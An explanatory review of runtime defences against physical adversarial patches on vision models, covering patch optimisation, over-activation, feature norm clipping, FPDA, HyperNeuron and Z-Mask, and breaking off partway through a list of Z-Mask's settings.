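# How reliable are runtime defences against physical adversarial attacks on vision models?

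## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what must a runtime defence do?

A physical adversarial attack is an object or pattern that someone places in a real scene to make a vision model give a wrong output. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a bounded piece of image, usually printable, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to mislead a model. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, then a standard image classifier, labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of an adversarial patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

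In a physical attack, the attacker never touches the camera, the software or the image file, which is why these attacks worry people who build cars, surveillance systems and robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) lists misread traffic signs and failed surveillance among the likely results, and notes that a robot's perception errors carry over into its plans and movements.

A runtime defence works while the model is running and doesn't change its trained weights. It looks for the part of the image, or of the model's internal features, that the attack has corrupted, and suppresses that part.

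### What a vision model outputs

An image classifier outputs one probability per class for the whole image. An object detector outputs a list of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class and a confidence score. The software then discards entries whose scores fall below a threshold. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel. For N classes and an image of H × W pixels, it outputs N numbers for each pixel.

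A convolutional network, the classic architecture for all of these tasks, processes the picture in a sequence of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter responds to one kind of visual feature, such as an edge or a texture. One filter's responses form a grid called a channel, and each number in the grid is an activation. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an internal layer of a detector in which the part that corresponds to a stop sign is a block of 3 × 3 × 256 activations, or a 3 × 3 grid in each of 256 channels.

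The grid keeps the layout of the picture at a smaller scale. To find the stop sign inside the layer, Zhao and colleagues multiply its pixel coordinates by the ratio of the layer's width to the image's width. Dividing by the same ratio traces a strange activation back to a place in the image, precisely in shallow layers (near the input, with fine grids) and roughly in deep ones (near the output, with coarse grids). Much of what runtime defences do depends on this mapping.

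### How an attacker makes a patch

The earliest attacks on neural image classifiers altered image files. An attacker used the model's gradients to compute how each pixel should change to make a wrong class more probable, then shifted all the pixels by amounts too small to notice. This noise tends to stop working once it is printed and filmed. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the loss to two stages that a digital attack skips. During manufacture, a printer drops fine detail. A camera then records the object in varying light and weather, and from different distances and angles. Most physical attackers therefore make a large, visible change to a small area instead.

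Visibility alone isn't enough, though, because a pattern tuned for one photograph may fail in the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker simulates the printing and filming inside the optimisation, so that the pattern has to work across all the variations at once. For a patch, Brown and colleagues set an objective that, in slightly simplified notation, reads

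$$p^{*} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\; \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\log P\big(c \mid A(p,x,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the patch's pixel values, which the attacker can adjust. The attacker randomly draws an image x from a large collection, a transformation t (such as a rotation or a change of size) and a location l in the image. A applies t to the patch and pastes it into x at l. P is the probability that the model then assigns to c, the attacker's target class. 𝔼 is the average over the random draws, and arg max gives the patch p* for which that average is highest.

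In practice, the attacker samples some images, positions and transformations, pastes the patch in, runs the model, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts them slightly. The attacker then repeats the process with new samples. Changing the quantity in the brackets changes the attack. For instance, *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) averages over random brightness, contrast, noise, position and scale, and maximises the model's error without targeting a particular wrong answer.

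Averaging over images makes the patch independent of the scene, so one person can post the file and others can print it and use it in places its maker has never seen. Averaging over transformations keeps the patch working only under variation that resembles the simulation, and no simulation captures the physical world exactly. Athalye and colleagues found it sufficient to approximate effects such as lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer. They printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and took 100 photos of it from many viewpoints. InceptionV3, a classifier of that period, labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in 2. A baseball optimised to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photos. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger pattern.

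Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier labels the patch instead of the banana because the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. A classifier has to pick one label for a picture that may hold several things, so, on their account, it learns to find the most salient one. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was far less effective than the optimised patch. By the same reasoning, they predicted that a detector or segmentation model would label the patch itself "toaster" and handle the rest of the image normally.

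That prediction has not held up in general. Attackers have since made detectors miss objects well away from the patch, as *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes. Rossolini and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads in BiseNet, a segmentation model for street scenes, by scoring only the pixels outside the patch. The model's mIoU, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions on which 1 is perfect, was 0.687 on clean images, 0.653 with a random pattern covering about 9% of the frame, and 0.220 with an optimised patch of the same size. The patch's content therefore caused most of the harm, which extended far beyond the patch's edges. A defence that blanks out the patch might restore the model's predictions across the rest of the frame.

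### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

The only goal of an attack on a classifier is to make it output a wrong label. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Detectors can be attacked in more ways, and *Connecting the Dots* (2020) lists hiding and appearing attacks alongside mislabelling. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, which requires pushing either the box's confidence or the class probability below the detector's threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign on an empty roadside.

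Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers in one respect, because they usually watch a moving scene and a pattern has to keep working from frame to frame as its apparent size and angle change. Zhao and colleagues (2018) designed patterns for distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. Their best success rate against two detectors of the time, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, was 92.4%. Outdoors, they report success rates above 60% for YOLO v3 and above 78% for Faster R-CNN. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that use clothing, 3D-printed objects and projected light as well as flat patches.

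An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. It uses gray-box for anything in between. Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, but a black-box attacker can optimise the patch on other models and hope that it also fools the target. Brown and colleagues did this with four classifiers and then tested the patch on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a third-party image recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

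When a model has a defence, the attacker may or may not know about it, and papers use different terms for these cases. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the defence in their definition of white-box. *UnMask* (2020), which proposes a defence for classifiers, assumes an attacker who has full access to the model but is unaware of the defence, and calls this gray-box. A claim that a defence withstands "white-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is used. It is clearer to state whether the attacker knew nothing, knew the model, or knew the model and the defence and aimed at both. The last is called an adaptive attack and is by far the hardest test.

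### What the defence has to do

The main alternative to a runtime defence is adversarial training, which changes the model's weights. Developers attack the model while it trains and teach it to answer correctly anyway, which usually makes it less accurate on clean images. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that the usual version, which trains against faint noise over the whole image, worked poorly against adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs. A runtime defence is added to a finished model and can also raise an alarm and identify the object responsible, but it has to find the attack first.

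The work divides into four steps:

1. Score every location in the image for how suspicious it is. The result is a heatmap.
2. Decide from the scores whether there is an attack at all. If there isn't, leave the image alone.
3. Mark the attacked region, by turning the heatmap into a defence mask that says which pixels or features have to go.
4. Remove the region's influence and let the model work with what remains.

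*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) carries out the last step in a simple way, by blanking out the patch and passing the image to a classifier or detector that has not been retrained. Raising an alarm is not enough, because even perfect detection leaves open what the system should conclude about the image, as Wu and colleagues point out. For example, a car that has correctly detected a patch still has to determine whether there is a pedestrian in front of it.

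Rossolini and colleagues put the aim of a masking defence into a formula. With the loss written out as a word, it reads

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(f(\tilde{x}\odot M(\tilde{x})),\,y\big)\;\approx\;\mathrm{Loss}\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

The clean image is x, and x̃ is the same image with the patch in it. M(x̃) is the defence mask, a grid the size of the image with 0 where the defence removes a pixel and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which blanks out the pixels where the mask is 0. The model is f, the correct output is y, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from y. In words, the model should do about as well on the masked attacked image as on the clean one. Researchers can check this only in experiments, because neither the clean image nor the correct output is available in deployment.

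Even with a perfect mask, a model will usually perform slightly worse than on clean images, because the patch overwrites the pixels beneath it and the defence can only guess what was there. A fairer target is the model's performance when something meaningless covers the same area. Rossolini and colleagues measured this for Faster R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detector's mAP (mean average precision, where higher is better) was 0.357 on clean images, 0.308 with a random pattern of 200 × 200 pixels, and 0.164 with an optimised patch of the same size. So about a quarter of the drop came from covering part of the image, and masking could at best undo the other three quarters.

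A defence can fail in four ways. The simplest is to miss the attack. The scores stay too low to trigger the defence, so the model runs on the attacked image without protection.

A false alarm is the opposite error, and it does harm even when there is no attacker. Xu and colleagues detect patches by their dense texture, which natural images mostly lack, but some harmless objects have it too. A defence that blanks out a pedestrian in a busy patterned coat can hide them from the vision model, just as a hiding attack would. Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because nearly every frame a deployed camera records is clean. At 30 frames a second, one false alarm per hundred frames damages a frame about every three seconds. Raising the alarm threshold reduces these errors but lets more attacks through.

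A defence can also detect an attack correctly but mask the wrong area. A mask that is too small leaves part of the patch visible, which may be enough for the attack to work. A mask that is too large or off to one side covers objects the model needs to detect.

The fourth failure is that a correctly placed mask can remove information the detector needs. *DetectorGuard* distinguishes patches that lie over the target object, close to it, and far from it. Blanking out a distant patch does little harm, but blanking out one that covers the face of a stop sign may leave too little of the sign to detect, which is what the attacker wanted. *DetectorGuard* limits the patch to a size at which a person could still recognise the object, but a model may need to see more of the object than a person does. Finding the patch more accurately doesn't help in that case, because the model has to be able to recognise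 a half-covered sign.

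## Why do adversarial patches cause unusually strong activations, and does limiting them help?

A patch usually covers a small part of the image but has to change the model's output for much or all of it. In convolutional networks, it tends to do so through over-activation, meaning that internal feature values at the positions corresponding to the patch rise far above those the same layer produces on clean images. A defender can use these high values to find the patch, or cap them directly without locating it.

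### Why a small region needs large values

In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer outputs a coarse grid with a feature vector (one number per channel) at each position. The network averages these vectors over all positions (global average pooling) and scores each class by taking the dot product of the average and that class's weight vector. Every position counts equally in the average, so a patch that affects only a few positions can outweigh the rest only by making each of those positions contribute more.

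Suppose the grid has 100 positions and the patch controls 5 of them. If each of the other 95 adds one point to the score for "banana", the 5 must add more than 19 points each, on average, for "toaster" to score higher. The contribution of each position's vector depends on how well it lines up with the class's weights and on its norm, or length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Better alignment can make up some of the difference, and a larger norm has to supply the rest.

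Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, turned this reasoning into a numerical estimate for universal patches, meaning patches that work on many images and in many positions. In simplified notation, it reads

$$R=\frac{\max\|f^{*}\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|\tilde f\|}\;>\;\frac{n}{\sqrt{2}}\,s$$

Here f̃ is the feature vector at a position on the clean image, and f* is the change the patch causes there. The grid has n positions, and s is the share of the patch's total influence that falls on the position it affects most. Over-activation occurs because this influence is concentrated. If it were spread evenly over the grid, s would be 1/n and the bound would be only 0.71, so the patch would not need unusually large values anywhere.

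Convolution concentrates a patch's effect in nearby features. A deep feature can draw on a large part of the image, but it depends mostly on pixels near the centre of that area, with a weight that falls off roughly like a bell curve. Ordinary networks set no hard limit beyond this, but some defenders build networks in which each feature can draw on only a small area. *PatchGuard* (2020) relies on this design, which forces an attacker to create a small region of abnormally high feature values.

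For ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues calculated a bound of 2.2, and the measured ratio exceeded it on 99.2% of the test images. That is good agreement, but the bound is an estimate and rests on several assumptions:

- The patch causes nearly the same change in every image.
- The weight vectors of the true class and the attacker's class are at right angles, and the attacker's is no longer than the other.
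- The clean image adds almost nothing to the score of the attacker's class, and the constant terms in the scores are negligible.
- The clean features and the patch's features both line up with the class weights as well as geometry allows.

The last assumption lowers the bound by treating the patch's features as perfectly aligned, but raises it by treating the clean features the same way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks generally don't reach perfect alignment in either case. A patch could therefore succeed below the bound if the clean features were poorly aligned.

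Semantic segmentation has no pooling step over the whole picture, so it needs a different argument. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis, considers a single pixel that the attacker wants to mislabel. Let h be the pixel's feature vector on the clean image, ĥ the change that the patch causes, and w̄ the weights of the attacker's class minus those of the correct class. The pixel gets the wrong label, with high confidence, if w̄ · (h + ĥ) is well above zero. In terms of lengths and angles, this requires

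$$\|\hat h\|\cos(\hat h,\bar w)\;\gg\;\alpha\,\|h\|,\qquad \alpha=-\cos(h,\bar w)$$

Rossolini assumes that a universal patch pushes features almost exactly along w̄, so the cosine on the left is about 1, and that α is also close to 1 in a well-trained model. Under these assumptions, the change in the features must be much larger than the original feature vector, and so must their sum. A patch's influence also fades with distance, so affecting a faraway pixel takes an even stronger signal from the patch.

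The thesis presents this as a proof, but the conclusion depends mostly on the "much greater than" sign. To flip the label, w̄ · (h + ĥ) only has to exceed zero. A change slightly longer than h and pointing the opposite way would achieve that and leave a very short vector. Even a confident mistake requires only a vector like that of an ordinary pixel of the attacker's class. The argument is more convincing for universal patches, since one fixed pattern has to work in many different scenes and cannot adapt its change to each.

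### How the effect grows with depth

Yu and colleagues also measured the ratio R at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages. Because shallow feature maps are less smooth, they used the mean change at the patch's centre here instead of the maximum. R averaged 1.05 after the first stage, 1.80 after the second, 2.98 after the third and 3.39 in the final feature map. The effect stayed centred on the patch and accumulated with depth.

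Part of the explanation is that each layer keeps the layout of the one before it, so a block of strong activations tends to produce another at the matching place. Yu and colleagues reason backwards, from a layer's output to its input. They treat a convolution as an invertible filter and show that the inverse filter's response decays exponentially with distance. Large values around the patch in the output therefore suggest large values around the same place in the input.

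Rossolini and colleagues saw a similar pattern in detectors and segmentation models. Harmless parts of the scene can also over-activate shallow layers, but only the patch's excess activation carried through to the deeper layers, where it grew. Their masking defence, Z-Mask, combines shallow and deep layers for this reason. They do not explain why patches affect some layers more than others, and they chose which layers to monitor by experiment. All of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Transformers combine information across the image differently, so they need separate tests.

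### Detectors that look for the excess

*LanCe* (Xu, Yu and Chen, 2019) provided early evidence from synthetic images. It used activation maximisation, which starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make one chosen neuron respond more strongly. Three patterns constrained to look like recognisable objects had an average activation of 3.5, while three meaningless-looking patterns made without those constraints averaged 110, about 31 times as much. Six patterns are a small sample, and none of them was an actual attack, but the comparison shows that a network can produce activations far above the natural range, which an attacker's optimisation can exploit.

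Their defence, also called LanCe, uses activations to decide where to look. For images, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier once and note the predicted class.
2. Add up the activations at each position of the last convolutional layer, and crop the picture around the strongest source.
3. Convert the crop into a map of its spatial frequencies, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and compare this with a stored reference for the predicted class.
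4. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, replace each pixel of the suspected patch with the average of its eight neighbours and run the classifier again.

The alarm therefore depends on the crop's texture rather than the size of the activations. Xu, Yu and Chen made patches on Inception-V3 and used them to attack that model, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. LanCe detected 89% to 91% of the attacks, and repairing the images raised accuracy from about 10% to between 90% and 91.5%. The patches were not optimised against the defence, and the results do not include a false-alarm rate on clean images.

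A more direct test measures the total excess activation in a layer. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) proposes HyperNeuron (HN) to detect patterns that mislead a network on many different inputs. HN selects strong activations in one layer, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. It can raise an alarm but does not locate the pattern.

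The Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA), from 2022, adapts this idea to semantic segmentation, where a layer may hold far more activations than in a classifier. Rossolini describes its calculation, which in simplified notation reads

$$c_{i,j}=\max_k |h_{k,i,j}|,\qquad z_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{score}=\sum_{z_{i,j}>\theta} z_{i,j}$$

At each position (i, j), FPDA keeps only the largest absolute activation across the channels k, leaving a single grid. It then subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, both calculated beforehand from 1,000 clean images. Only values above the cut-off θ, the 99.9th percentile of the normalised clean values, enter the sum. If the resulting score exceeds a second threshold, FPDA flags the image. Developers set that threshold using another 1,000 clean images and attacked copies of them.

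FPDA's main advantage over HN is speed. HN increased the running time of segmentation models by between 20% (on ICNet) and 50% (on BiseNet), whereas FPDA added only a small delay. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, FPDA perfectly separated clean images from patched ones on BiseNet across a range of thresholds. The patches measured from 150 × 300 to 300 × 600 pixels, and larger ones produced higher scores.

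Those patches were digital, and printing weakened the signal. For a test with a printed patch in front of a camera, Rossolini had to lower the threshold until FPDA flagged 1% of the clean calibration images. FPDA flagged the last two of the five frames shown from that test. In the first three, which it passed, the patch changed the label of less than 15% of the pixels outside it. Covering the patch with white pixels brought the scores of the two flagged frames well below the threshold, which indicates that the patch, rather than the scene, caused the high scores.

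A larger physical test used APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches optimised to cause false detections. Rossolini and colleagues mixed these with 1,000 clean photographs from COCO and measured the AUC, the probability that an attack detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). HN reached 0.975 on the object detector Faster R-CNN and 0.980 on RetinaNet, while its faster successor, FPDA, reached 0.960 and 0.953. These are strong results, but the attacked and clean photographs came from different collections, so differences in the scenes may have raised or lowered the scores.

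### Patches that keep activations low

If a defence looks for over-activation, the obvious countermove is to design a patch that avoids it. Rossolini and colleagues built this into the attack itself, with what they call activation-aware patch optimisation:

$$\hat\delta_\beta=\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\,L_{OZ}+\beta\,L_{Adv}\big]$$

The attacker adjusts the patch δ to lower two losses, averaged over many images and placements. L_Adv falls as the patch does more harm to the model's output. L_OZ measures the average over-activation at the patch's location in the layers that the defence monitors. When the weight β is 1, the patch is an ordinary attack. Lower values of β give more priority to keeping activations low.

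In the thesis, Rossolini tested a closely related version against FPDA and HN on ICNet, raising β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At low β, both detectors did poorly, but the patches also did little harm, and the model's mIoU stayed close to its value with a random pattern of the same size. As β rose, the patches did more damage and became easier to detect. For scale, Rossolini and colleagues report an mIoU of 0.746 for ICNet with a random 600 × 300 pattern and 0.430 with an ordinary optimised patch of that size.

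The threshold determines how much damage undetected patches can do. When Rossolini and colleagues set it to suit patches with β = 0.8, FPDA reliably caught only those with β of 0.8 or more, with no false alarms on the clean images. Patches below that level were weaker but not necessarily harmless. They found a similar relationship on DDRNet, another segmentation model. HN, FPDA and Z-Mask all detected the ordinary patches perfectly, and Z-Mask remained more effective than the other two as β fell.

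These experiments show a correlation between harm and over-activation for the attacks tested, but they do not prove that a harmful patch must over-activate the network. Each patch came from a gradient search, which can settle on a mediocre solution and miss a better one. Combining the two aims into a weighted sum can also miss some compromises between them, however finely the attacker varies β. A different attack might find a patch that does serious harm with ordinary-looking activations, and neither of the formal arguments above rules this out unless its assumptions hold.

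### Capping the values without finding the patch

A defender can also skip detection and limit how large any feature vector may become. Feature norm clipping (FNC), the method that Yu and colleagues built on their analysis, adds a small operation after several modules of a convolutional classifier:

$$g_{i,j}=\frac{f_{i,j}}{\|f_{i,j}\|}\,\min\!\big(\|f_{i,j}\|,\;\alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

At each position, f is the incoming feature vector and g is the outgoing one. The bar marks the average norm over all positions in the current image, and α is a constant that worked best between 1.0 and 1.1 on ImageNet. FNC leaves a vector unchanged if its norm is below α times the average, and otherwise shortens it to that limit without changing its direction.

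If the vectors at four positions have norms of 10, 11, 9 and 60, and the last belongs to the patch, the patch accounts for 60 of 90, or 67% of the total. Capping each norm at 12 reduces the patch's share to 12 of 42, or 29%. The patch's vector still points towards the attacker's class, but the other three can now outweigh it.

The cap of 12 in this example is fixed, but FNC calculates its cap from the image, including the patch. The four original norms average 22.5, so with α = 1 the patch would keep a norm of 22.5 and a share of 43%. The cap is this high because the patch fills a quarter of the grid. On a grid of 49 positions, with 48 norms of 10 and one of 60, the average is only 11, and α = 1.1 gives a cap of about 12. Clipping at several depths also helps, because each pass can remove some of what the previous one left.

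Yu and colleagues tested FNC on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with patches that they had optimised against the defended network. The attack, called LaVAN, tries to raise the score of the attacker's class above that of the class the model originally chose. With α = 1.1, the classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| Classifier | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, FNC | Patched images, no defence | Patched images, FNC |
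|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.8% | 48.9% |

FNC recovered much of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3 to 6 percentage points. In the same test on ResNet-50, a version of *PatchGuard* reached 31.6% on patched images, though it was designed for networks with a much smaller field of view. FNC lost its advantage on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, where both methods reached 54.9%. Combining FNC with Wu and colleagues' adversarial training raised the figure to 67.3%.

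FNC adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation. It has no weights to train, but developers need to run the training data through the network again to adjust the network's normalisation statistics. FNC is therefore slightly more intrusive than a detector that only reads activations.

FNC's failures fit the explanation of why it works, because clipping limits the patch but cannot strengthen the real object. In one picture of chocolate sauce, the clipped patch still determined the label, probably because the sauce had too little texture to produce strong features. A patch four times as wide as it was high, which spreads its influence across more of the grid, cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4% (with α = 1.0). *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FNC's protection of a person detector disappeared once attackers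 enlarged a patch designed against it.

Yu and colleagues' analysis depends on the patch being universal. When they instead optimised a patch for a single image, accuracy under FNC fell only to 50.6%, and they could not explain why the defence still worked so well. Strong activations may therefore also occur with patches that their theory does not cover, at least among those they tested. Some of the same researchers continued this work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025).

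Because FNC acts on every image, it also shortens strong features that belong to real objects. Kim, Yu and Ro (2022), in *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy*, proposed a more selective method, known as APE. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, APE looks for outlying feature values at several levels of the network to locate the suspicious region, and then clips outliers in the first layer within that region only. In outline, the operation is

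$$g_{i,j}=\begin{cases}\operatorname{clip}(f_{i,j}) & \text{inside the detected region}\\ f_{i,j} & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

where "clip" stands for whatever rule limits the outlying values. Clipping in the first layer reduces the excess before it can build up in deeper ones, and features outside the region keep their full strength. In return, APE gives up FNC's main convenience, because it has to locate the patch first.

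## How are activations turned into a heatmap and a mask?

APE clips only inside a suspicious region, so it works only if it locates that region well. Most of Z-Mask, the masking defence by Rossolini and colleagues, is devoted to locating such regions. The model runs once on the image, and Z-Mask turns the activations of several layers into a heatmap. If the heatmap is abnormal enough, Z-Mask blacks out the suspicious pixels and the model runs again on the masked image.

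Rossolini and colleagues published the method at the AAAI conference in 2023. They tested it on six convolutional models from before 2022: the segmentation networks DDRNet, BiseNet and ICNet, and the object detectors Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD. The procedure is the same for all six because it uses internal feature maps rather than the model's final output.

### From activations to a heatmap

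An activation of 5 may be ordinary in one channel and extreme in another. Z-Mask therefore converts each activation into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the channel's usual value:

$$z_{k,i,j}=\frac{h_{k,i,j}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The activation of channel k at position (i, j) is h, and μ and σ are that channel's mean and standard deviation on clean images. An activation of 5 has a Z-score of 6 in a channel with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but a Z-score of 0.5 in a channel with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

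A single high Z-score is weak evidence of a patch, since clean images also produce isolated spikes, whereas a patch raises a contiguous block of values. Average pooling separates the two cases by replacing each value with the mean of the window around it. In a 3 × 3 window, a single Z-score of 6 among eight zeros averages about 0.67, while a full block of sixes still averages 6.

The hard part is choosing the window. A small one lets through harmless objects along with the patch, and a large one blurs the patch's outline. Z-Mask applies several windows in turn, from the largest to the smallest. If we leave out the resizing of the maps, stage s calculates

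$$a_s=A_s(z)\odot\frac{a_{s-1}}{\max|a_{s-1}|},\qquad a_0=1$$

A_s(z) is the map of Z-scores after average pooling with the s-th window, and max|a_{s−1}| is the largest absolute value in the previous stage's result. Each stage pools the original Z-scores and uses the previous result, scaled to a peak of 1, only as a weight. This weight favours regions where the larger window gave a high average.

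Suppose a grid of zeros contains a 3 × 3 block of sixes and, far away from it, a lone six. A 3 × 3 window averages 6 at the centre of the block and 0.67 at the lone six, a ratio of 9. A 5 × 5 window averages 54/25 = 2.16 and 6/25 = 0.24 at the same points, and dividing by the peak of 2.16 gives weights of 1 and 0.11. Multiplying the 3 × 3 averages by these weights gives 6 and 0.07, which raises the ratio to 81.

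The weights also sharpen the outline. With the 3 × 3 window alone, the cell in the middle of the block's edge scores 4 and its neighbour just outside scores 2. The weights leave the edge cell at 4 but reduce its neighbour to 1.33.

Only the weights are on a scale from 0 to 1, so the final map stays in units of Z-scores. This matters for the alarm because, if Z-Mask scaled every final map to a peak of 1, the highest-scoring spot in a clean image would score as high as a patch.

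To finish the heatmap for a layer l, Z-Mask takes the absolute values after the last stage, m, and averages them over the layer's C channels:

$$H^{(l)}_{i,j}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}|a_{m,k,i,j}|$$

Because of the order of operations, positive and negative Z-scores cancel within a window, so a channel contributes strongly only if it departs from normal in the same direction over most of the window. Averaging over channels also dilutes the signal from a patch that affects only a few of them. If 16 of 256 channels have a value of 6 and the others stay at 0, the heatmap value is 0.375. FPDA avoids this dilution by keeping only the strongest channel at each position, but one noisy channel can then raise the score.

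To justify the cascade, Rossolini and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those from single windows of different sizes, on RetinaNet and DDRNet. In shallow layers, small windows didn't highlight the patch as one connected region and also highlighted harmless objects, while large windows located the patch inaccurately. The cascade outlined the patch more cleanly. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the defended model would lose with a single well-chosen window.

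### Combining shallow and deep layers

Z-Mask resizes all the maps to a common grid, so it can compare them cell by cell. It merges the heatmaps from a set of shallow layers, S, and those from a second set, D, which contains deeper layers:

$$H_S=\max_{l\in S}H^{(l)},\qquad H_D=\max_{l\in D}H^{(l)}$$

The maximum applies at each cell separately, so a strong response in one layer is enough to mark a location.

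The shallow heatmap is precise but also marks harmless things. Even a rectangle of random noise strongly over-activates the shallow layers of RetinaNet and DDRNet. Because only an optimised patch's excess grows with depth, a high value in the deep heatmap is much better evidence of an attack, though its position is vague. Z-Mask uses the deep heatmap to select a region and the shallow one to draw the outline within it:

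$$\tilde M=T_2\big(T_1(H_D)\odot H_S\big),\qquad T(u)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(w_2\tanh(w_1u+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

M̃ is a soft mask, with values near 1 where Z-Mask detects a likely patch and near 0 elsewhere. T₁ and T₂ are soft thresholds that map low inputs to values near 0 and high inputs to values near 1, with a smooth transition between them. This smoothness lets developers fit the weights w and offsets b by gradient descent. A hard threshold would prevent this because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

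In an invented example, a street scene contains a patch, a hedge and a stretch of road. Both thresholds have w₁ = 1, b₁ = −3, w₂ = 5 and b₂ = 0, so the midpoint of each transition is at an input of 3.

| Area | H_S | H_D | T₁(H_D) | T₁(H_D) × H_S | M̃ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 4.89 | 0.99 |
| Hedge | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

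The shallow heatmap alone can't tell the hedge from the patch. After multiplication by the thresholded deep heatmap, only the patch survives.

In the actual settings, Rossolini and colleagues also put shallow layers into D, so that Z-Mask can flag objects that are abnormal but not adversarial, such as the noise rectangle. Because H_D is a maximum, a strong response in one of these shallow layers can pass the filter without support from a deep layer. On DDRNet, both layers in D are also in S, and the two heatmaps differ only in the number of layers and in the pooling windows. The filtering then depends on the larger windows used for D, which average out responses to harmless objects smaller than a typical patch.

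Z-Mask may reduce accuracy on images that contain a random pattern. On such images, DDRNet's mIoU was 0.761 without a defence and 0.731 with Z-Mask. On the other five models, Z-Mask lowered the score by at most 0.007.

### The alarm, the mask and the second pass

The soft mask always has a highest point, even on a clean image, so Z-Mask needs a separate test of whether to act at all. It calculates a detection score:

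$$d=\frac{\sum_{i,j} H_S\,H_D\,\tilde M}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde M}$$

Here d is the average of H_S × H_D over the image, weighted by the soft mask. In the street scene, if the patch fills 5% of the picture, the hedge 15% and the road the rest, d is about 18. Without the patch, H_S × H_D is at most 2.5 everywhere, so d is also at most 2.5. A threshold of 10 would separate the two images.

HN and FPDA use a sum, which increases with patch size. An average largely removes that dependence, but small patches are still at a disadvantage in the pooling if the windows are much larger than the patches.

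The last step is the binary mask. With λ₀ as the detection threshold,

$$M_{i,j}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d>\lambda_0 \text{ and } \tilde M_{i,j}>0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If d is at or below λ₀, M is 1 everywhere, which leaves the image unchanged, so Z-Mask can keep the model's first output. If d exceeds λ₀, Z-Mask multiplies the image by M, which turns the suspicious pixels black. The model then processes the masked image in a second forward pass, and the new output replaces the first.

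The second pass roughly doubles the model's computation on any frame that triggers the alarm, and the pooling adds time on every frame. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and measured 417 milliseconds per image for their version of Z-Mask, or between two and three images a second. They also found that simple ways of erasing a patch, such as filling it with black, generally work well, so Z-Mask's crude fill is probably not its weak point.

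### What developers have to fit for each model

Z-Mask leaves the model's weights alone, but it isn't ready to use on a new model. Developers have to settle five things:

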